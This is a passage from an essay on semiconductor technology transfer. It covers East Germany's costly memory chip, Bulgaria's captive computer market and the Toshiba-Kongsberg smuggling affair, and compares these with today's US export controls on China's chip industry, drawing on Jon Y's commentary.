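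According to Jon Y, Dresden made about 35,000 of these chips in 1988 and 1989, at a yield of 20 percent, and Toshiba could make that many in a day. Park also gives 35,000, for 1988 to 1990, but doesn't say whether all of them worked. The answer matters a lot:

- If 35,000 is the number of working chips, the factory attempted 35,000 / 0.2 = 175,000 and threw away 140,000.
- If 35,000 is the number attempted, only 7,000 worked.

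Factories usually count what passes the final test, so the first reading is the likelier one, but the figures don't settle it.

At the 100,000 chips a day that Park credits to Toshiba, 35,000 would be about eight hours' work, and 7,000 less than two.

Engineers can perform every step well and still get a yield of only 20 percent. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the yield is *pⁿ*, so a chip that takes 400 steps has a 20 percent yield when each step succeeds 99.6 percent of the time. An 80 percent yield would require a success rate of about 99.94 percent per step, or roughly a seventh as many failures, and Dresden ran too few wafers to reach that rate.

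Low yield accounts for only part of the chip's high cost. Marotz (2014), in *On the way to world class*, estimates that the chip would have cost 100 times as much as Toshiba's. Even if every one of Toshiba's chips had worked, a yield of 20 percent would account for only a factor of five. The remaining factor of twenty most likely came from spreading the cost of development and specially built equipment over so few chips.

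Honecker wanted to show the memory chip to Mikhail Gorbachev. Zatlin retells a story in which Gorbachev asked when mass production would begin, and his embarrassed hosts quickly ushered him away. East Germany never mass-produced the chip. Toshiba had already been mass-producing its version for two years and was developing a four-megabit chip. East Germany was further behind in processors and began mass-producing 16-bit ones seven and a half years after the Americans introduced them. The country's share of world electronics output fell from 0.8 to 0.4 percent in its last ten years. A secret study by East German economists concluded that the memory chip had not been worth the billions spent on it and had taken money from more useful electronics.

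The training was still useful after reunification. Dresden's engineers attracted Western companies, and the American chip maker AMD had invested about six billion dollars in the city by 2007. Park credits East Germany's spending on the chip and on training for today's "Silicon Saxony". Many of the same people did well once they had foreign partners, modern equipment and customers around the world.

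### Bulgaria's captive customers

Bulgaria copied too, but for a while it made a lot of money, as Jon Y recounts in *The Unlikely Rise and Collapse of the Bulgarian Computer*. According to TwinMind's summary of the video, the official Ivan Popov brought home a British ANITA calculator in 1964, and a team of three took it apart. They couldn't get its special counting tubes, so they redesigned it with transistors. Popov then won a five-year Soviet contract by claiming that Bulgaria already had large factories. When the Soviet bloc divided up work on the Unified System, Bulgaria got disks, tape storage and a processor, and earned profit margins of 200 to 300 percent. The Computer History Museum reports that Bulgaria eventually supplied 47 percent of the Eastern bloc's electronics exports, and that the Soviet military paid high prices for Bulgarian memory devices.

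Bulgaria sold electronics to 54 countries, but about 95 percent of the revenue came from the Soviet bloc, where customers could not buy elsewhere. It had stopped investing in chip-making in the 1970s, and its factory couldn't manufacture a calculator chip that its own institute had designed. A deal with the American company Rockwell might have helped. The two sides had reportedly agreed on a semiconductor contract, probably in the 1980s, when a state security man walked in and announced that nobody would sign it. In this account, Moscow objected because it thought the deal would bring Bulgaria too close to the United States. Washington might also have blocked it.

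After the Soviet Union collapsed, Bulgaria's customers could buy cheap computers from South Korea and Taiwan, and few still wanted the ones Bulgaria mass-produced. Employment in the Bulgarian industry fell from about 181,000 in 1990 to 30,000 within a few years. East Germany had a different problem, having spent heavily on a chip it couldn't mass-produce.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

The machine-tool sale that ended Ronneberger's deal was a much more successful smuggling operation. The Soviet navy wanted quieter submarines, and a smoothly cut propeller makes less noise. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) traces the purchase to Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links. Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow, and Wako approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. The big trading house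 C. Itoh brokered the export.

The first order, in April 1981, was for four milling machines at $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. The machines could shift or turn the cutter and the workpiece on nine axes at once, which is useful for cutting the twisted surface of a propeller blade. A second order in April 1983 added four five-axis machines for $10.7 million. The Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled the machines, along with software for designing and making propellers. Specialists set everything up at the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, and the Soviets got a five-year service agreement.

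COCOM prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's trade ministry that the first four machines were a simpler two-axis model, for a civilian plant in Leningrad that was improving the electricity supply. It passed off the second four as drilling machines. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers were for the simpler model, and labelled them "spare parts". Both governments approved the exports. WordDisk's *Toshiba Kongsberg scandal* dates the delivery of all eight machines to between December 1982 and 1984.

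Accounts differ on how the Americans found out. Mastanduno (2025) writes that in 1987 US intelligence analysts discovered Soviet propellers more advanced than any the Soviet Union had made before, and that an investigation then led to Toshiba and Kongsberg. King's College London gives a similar account and a second one, in which a Wako employee tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, and eventually went to COCOM in Paris. Both may be true, but if the informant was decisive, enforcement of the embargo depended on a dispute among the smugglers.

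It's also unclear how much the machines helped the submarines. One allegation was that they made the submarines twenty times quieter. If that means a twentieth of the sound power, and the sound spreads evenly in all directions, a listener would have to be about 4.5 times closer (the square root of 20) to pick up the same signal. That would be a serious loss for NATO. But only two of the large machines were in place by December 1983, so they can't explain any earlier improvement, and a submarine's engines and pumps also make noise. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, so it's hard to put much weight on any of them.

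Even so, the Soviets probably got far more out of these eight machines than East Germany got out of its chip designs. They bought finished machines, with software, installation and servicing. A navy needs only a modest number of propellers, so they didn't have to achieve high yields in mass production. And, as with rockets, the state cared whether the product worked.

After the scandal, the president of Toshiba Machine and two senior executives of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned, and police arrested several employees. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and banned C. Itoh from selling them machine tools for three months. A member of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager, but investigators were reluctant to look further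 into a state-owned firm.

Jon Y presents the affair as an example of how "weaknesses in the system caused a major lapse", and links it to old Western disagreements over trade with the Soviets. The system's clearest weakness, in King's College London's account, was that each government took its own exporters' word for what was in the crates. COCOM, with its tiny staff, had no way to check.

The penalties were also a weakness. A loss of $100 million is about three and a half times the $28.1 million that the two orders brought in. On sales alone, the smuggling was worthwhile as long as the chance of getting caught was below about 28 percent. The resignations and the damage to Toshiba's reputation added to the penalty, but an exporter in 1981 had little reason to expect them. Galeev and Sastry note that governments overlooked most evasions of the controls on strategic technology. They cite a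 ring that smuggled semiconductors from 1977 to 1980 and the diversion of an American VAX computer in 1983, both of which helped Soviet missile and aerospace design. Toshiba-Kongsberg was the only case that drew a strong American response.

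## From the Soviet Union to China, 2022 to 2026

Jon Y begins *Toshiba's Big Technology Export Scandal* with China. Peter Wennink, the head of ASML, had complained in an interview that the company "has already surrendered". It could no longer sell China its EUV lithography machines, which brought in half its turnover, and now it faced limits on the older DUV machines too. Wennink also pointed out that the United States would benefit, because Chinese factories without the best lithography have to buy very advanced etching and deposition machines to make up for it, and those come mainly from American companies.

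Jon Y says the West had the same disagreements over the Soviet Union. The 1978 quarrel over Sperry-Univac's computer for TASS is a good example, since the allies also suspected Washington then of looking after American firms. This parallel only concerns the countries selling the technology. In his interviews, he separately discusses whether China, as the buyer, will cope better than the Soviet Union did.

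In his 2022 video on Russia's chip makers, Jon Y describes a buyer that did lose its supplier. In late February 2022, TSMC announced that it would stop shipments to Russia under new sanctions. That cut off Russian firms such as Baikal and MCST, which design chips but rely on others to make them. Intel and AMD also stopped shipping. Jon Y credits Russia with some interesting designs but says its ability to make them has been falling further behind. Zelenograd had much the same problem in the 1980s.

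### What Jon Y has said about China

Around 2022, in his conversation with Hsu, Jon Y expected a "tough uphill climb" for China's chip industry and thought its home market was too small for it to really succeed. He said a country might manage to make an advanced chip for $152,000 apiece and put out a press release, but then have no use for it. "You don't have an industry if there's no one to buy your stuff", he said. He likewise thought that machines from SMEE, China's lithography company, technically worked but couldn't compete unless China lost access to foreign DUV machines. Still, he thought the Chinese were very good at "hammering at stuff until it finally works", and that the first two or three years wouldn't show whether they had succeeded.

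In August 2023 he discussed on the podcast Hear This Idea why transfers of chip technology so often fail. He said a newcomer needs a teacher and has to compete with strong companies that keep advancing. Many newcomers fail because they can't find a customer, even when their engineering is good enough. He was hesitant about "choke points", the places in a supply chain where one country can cut off another. China dominates the supply of many refined minerals, but he noted that other countries used to produce them and perhaps could again. He thought one could argue the same about chips.

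His fullest discussion of the controls came in October 2024, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The other guest was Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In September 2023, Dylan Patel, Ahmad and Xie had written in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". Asked whether he agreed, Jon Y answered that failure is "a tough word to say because what are we trying to achieve?" He did think it was "basically impossible" to stop the Chinese industry from progressing. He also doubted that lithography was as essential as people assumed, because other technologies develop to compensate when one is missing.

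Dwarkesh Patel then suggested that China's poor yields meant the controls had succeeded. "Success means they stop", Jon Y replied. "They're not stopping." This is a very demanding test, and COCOM would fail it too, since the Soviets never stopped. If the aim is only to add years to the technology gap, poor yields count as a success.

Dylan Patel argued that if Washington wants to keep Chinese AI behind, it should let China buy chips slightly better than the ones it can make, so that China's own chip industry has few customers. In 2024 the rules did the reverse, since Western companies could sell China equipment good enough to make better chips than the ones Nvidia could legally sell there. Patel compared the yearly tightening of the rules to taking one piece at a time out of a jigsaw puzzle, which shows China exactly which piece to make next.

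By January 2025, when he spoke to Stratechery, Jon Y had arguments on both sides. He had read Chinese textbooks on chip-making and thought the writers knew the subject well. The hard part, he said, was turning that knowledge into a business, because that takes volume and buyers willing to risk their money, and "the wafer volumes aren't there yet". He thought losing foreign equipment makers would be "immensely damaging", because even managers in TSMC's lithography section rely on suppliers to tell them how to use the machines. He was even more pessimistic about China matching Japan in chemicals.

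But he also remembered how good the Soviets and East Germans had been at getting banned equipment, and wouldn't be surprised to see such equipment turn up in China. A gap of about three years wouldn't surprise him either. He added that three to five years pass quickly, and that everyone would then be amazed at how fast China had caught up. He was mostly commenting on how people perceive such a gap, and he didn't name a year in which China would close it.

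In 2022 he stressed the size of the home market, and later the determination of a government that has "believed it for a long time, but now they really believe it". Throughout, he has insisted on volume and paying customers. He wouldn't recommend a policy to Hsu, and he doesn't recommend one in his later interviews either.

### The Soviet causes applied to China

Jon Y makes two direct comparisons between China and the Soviet bloc. One is the remark about banned equipment. The other came up in a discussion with Dylan Patel about Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs the country's leading AI chips. Jon Y said the Soviets could never mass-produce what they stole, then added "but now you have China". He thought espionage couldn't explain Huawei's success and that "it has to be something else". He mentioned the company's culture of "struggle" and China's "9-9-6" schedule of working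 from nine to nine, six days a week.

The rest of the comparison extends his Soviet account to a country he wasn't describing.

**Commercial demand.** Jon Y's main explanation for the Soviet failure was that factory managers working to quotas had little use for computers. China has plenty of companies that want chips. According to the think tank CSIS, in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Chinese capacity for older types of chip grew four times faster than world demand from 2014 to 2025 and is now about half the world total. Because capacity grew so much faster than demand, government support probably explains part of the growth. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to have half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

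The controls helped create this demand. Jon Y told Hsu that Chinese consumers would "choose with their wallets" and buy the better foreign product, but they can't if it isn't for sale. CSIS reports that Chinese buyers of older chips are also switching to local suppliers, partly as a hedge against future controls.

**Incentives.** A protected market can make suppliers lazy, as Bulgaria's computer makers discovered when their Soviet bloc customers became free to buy elsewhere. A Chinese company that can't get Nvidia's best chips is also a captive customer, but it has to compete with other AI companies. That gives it a strong reason to demand better chips, which the typical buyer of an ES computer lacked. Jon Y worries more about political interference. He told Dwarkesh Patel that if Beijing gathered all its computing power in one place, it might put "an idiot bureaucrat" in charge and create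 a single point of failure. That hadn't happened in 2024, and some of the best Chinese models came from DeepSeek, a company with no obvious state backing.

**Volume.** In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Dylan Patel had estimated in 2024 that a wafer gave 50 to 80 good AI chips, despite bad yields. At 50 per wafer, SMIC's advanced lines could turn out as many chips in half a day as Dresden's 35,000 memory chips of 1988 and 1989:

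- 35,000 chips / 50 per wafer = 700 wafers
- 45,000 wafers a month / 30 days = 1,500 wafers a day

SMIC uses much of this capacity for phones and other products, so it makes far fewer AI chips than these figures would allow. The processors also need fast memory, which Jon Y called the main bottleneck for AI hardware in 2023. Even so, China's chip industry has clearly got past the stage where East Germany's stopped.

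China hired people who had already run advanced factories, whereas East Germany refused to let Werner Hartmann even visit the United States and Japan. Jon Y told Dwarkesh Patel about Richard Chang, the founder of SMIC, who sold his Taiwanese chip company to TSMC, then moved to Shanghai and brought over a "conga line" of Taiwanese engineers. Liang Mong Song, one of TSMC's top researchers, left after losing a fight for promotion. He helped Samsung catch up with TSMC and then joined SMIC, and SMIC also advanced very quickly.

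Jon Y now gives such hiring more weight than he did around 2022. He told Hsu then that hiring a hardware engineer was like hiring someone from Google, because you get a name but still have to find out what the person can do. By 2024 he credited Taiwanese talent with many of the Chinese industry's spurts of growth.

Zelenograd had to develop nearly all its own equipment, while China could buy most of its machines openly. Dylan Patel said in 2024 that China had recently accounted for about 48 percent of revenue at ASML and 45 percent at Applied Materials, a big American equipment maker. He also said that the American restrictions covered SMIC's advanced plant in Shanghai but not the whole company, so SMIC could import machines to Beijing, declare them to be for 28-nanometre chips, and use them for 5-nanometre ones. If he is right, this is close to what Toshiba Machine did when it described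 nine-axis milling machines as two-axis ones.

EUV machines are the exception. They use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best DUV machines, so they can print much finer lines. SMIC instead uses multi-patterning, which splits a dense pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another on the same layer. The German technology site Heise reports in *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* that SMIC now apparently exposes some layers up to four times.

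Each extra exposure adds steps that can go wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chip has 20 fine layers, each exposure involves ten steps, and each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. With one exposure per layer, the yield from those steps is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. With four, it is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45 percent. A factory that needs more exposures can therefore be as careful as TSMC and still throw away far more chips.

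China is trying to reduce this handicap. *China's secret EUV machine*, from the newsletter Chip Briefing, summarises a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that Chinese factories had upgraded their ASML DUV machines beyond what the controls were meant to allow. It also covers a Reuters report on China's effort to build an EUV machine. Even with a working prototype, China would still have a lot to do, since ASML had one in 2001 and did not get to commercial chips until 2019.

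**Innovation after copying.** Jon Y told Hsu that technology brought over from Taiwan wouldn't matter much unless Chinese companies began to extend it. There are signs that they have. Dylan Patel said that Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, "looks nothing like" Nvidia's or Google's designs. More recently, SemiAnalysis described Huawei's plan to stack layers of circuitry, which packs in more transistors without finer printing. The research organisation Epoch AI has examined Huawei's 2026 roadmap and expects some of this work to arrive only in 2030. Soviet engineers had original ideas too, such as Zelenograd's single-chip computer of 1979, but they lacked factories that could make advanced chips in quantity, so manufacturing capacity remains the more important difference.

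### The dispute over COCOM

People who cite COCOM for or against today's controls disagree about whether it worked. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, write that the answer depends on the goal. If the goal was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, COCOM failed, because the Soviet Union threatened NATO for four decades. COCOM's members did keep a technological lead, but how much the embargo contributed to it is disputed.

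Lind and Mastanduno cite some evidence that the embargo helped. Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of how the Soviets acquired Western technology, concluded that it was "probably" an important constraint on their military. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a lead of that length means chips with two to almost six times as many transistors. But Mountain was judging his own programme, and other things also contributed to the lead. Shortly afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in using chips in weapons.

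Even Galeev and Sastry, who think COCOM worked, agree that the embargo leaked. The disagreement is over what the Soviets would have done with open access. Lind and Mastanduno think the biggest obstacle was the Soviet economy, which couldn't absorb or spread the technology it did get. On that view, more machines would have made little difference. China does absorb foreign technology, so it loses more chip production for each machine it can't buy than the Soviets would have, but it is also better able to develop a replacement.

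Lind and Mastanduno expect the second effect to dominate over time and the controls to become harder to hold together. COCOM's restrictions kept growing, partly because civilian technology also supports an army. The Bucy panel of 1976 even wanted controls on ordinary commercial computers, because it thought using them raised the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. The American controls on China have grown as well. The first Trump administration targeted particular companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration promised a "small yard" of restricted goods with a "high fence", but extended the controls to China's whole chip industry. In its first few months, the second Trump administration blacklisted eighty more Chinese firms.

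The allies also have less reason to cooperate than they did in the Cold War, because China threatens them less directly than the Soviet Union did and buys much more from them. They also no longer have COCOM to coordinate their controls. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and has obstructed updates to its lists, so Washington negotiates with a few governments at a time. In 2025 it asked Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML staff from servicing machines in China. The request targets the dependence on suppliers that Jon Y described to Stratechery, and ending the servicing might do more damage than another ban on sales.

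### Chips, machines and models in 2026

The ban on EUV sales has been the firmest of the controls. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reports that the Netherlands has restricted these $250 million machines since 2019. Fedasiuk and Torres think the controls have slowed China, but that older equipment is helping it narrow the gap in AI hardware. The chips in Huawei's Mate 80 phones, made with SMIC's newest process, are still less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre chips, according to measurements that Heise cites. TSMC began mass-producing its 5-nanometre chips in 2020, so by that measure SMIC was at least five years behind when the phones came out in late 2025, about the same as the CIA's estimate of the Soviet lag in the 1970s. The newsletter AI Central reports that SMIC was planning to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and was running a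 pilot 5-nanometre process.

The rules on finished chips have changed more often. The economics blogger Noah Smith notes in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* that Donald Trump has loosened them, though they still keep the best AI chips out of China. His administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200, an older chip much less powerful than the company's best ones, on condition that the chips stay inside China. Beijing told its companies to restrict Nvidia purchases to their operations abroad, so no order could satisfy both governments. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. COCOM's members used to argue over what Moscow should be allowed to buy, but in this case the Chinese government held up a sale that the American government had approved, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy from China's own chip makers.

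Some smuggling still works much as it did in the 1980s. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* reports that Huawei got thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through other companies, because TSMC didn't check its final customers carefully enough. The Soviets used the trading company Wako Koeki in a similar way. But SMIC had processed tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips by then, so the smuggled wafers supplemented SMIC's. Dylan Patel also thought in 2024 that only a small number of Nvidia chips were reaching China through Singapore and Malaysia.

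Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Apparently in late 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's own roadmap showed its next chip, due in 2026, as less powerful than its current best. Huawei can partly compensate by using more chips, and China can build power plants for them faster than the United States can. But to match Nvidia's computing power, Huawei would need five times as many chips now and seventeen times as many in 2027, and that many are hard to produce with SMIC's yields.

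Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less than Chinese chips do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, roughly equal to OpenAI's o1, released about four months earlier. DeepSeek had also used far less computing power. Carnegie thinks the controls probably contributed to this efficiency, because Chinese companies had to make do with fewer chips. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones.
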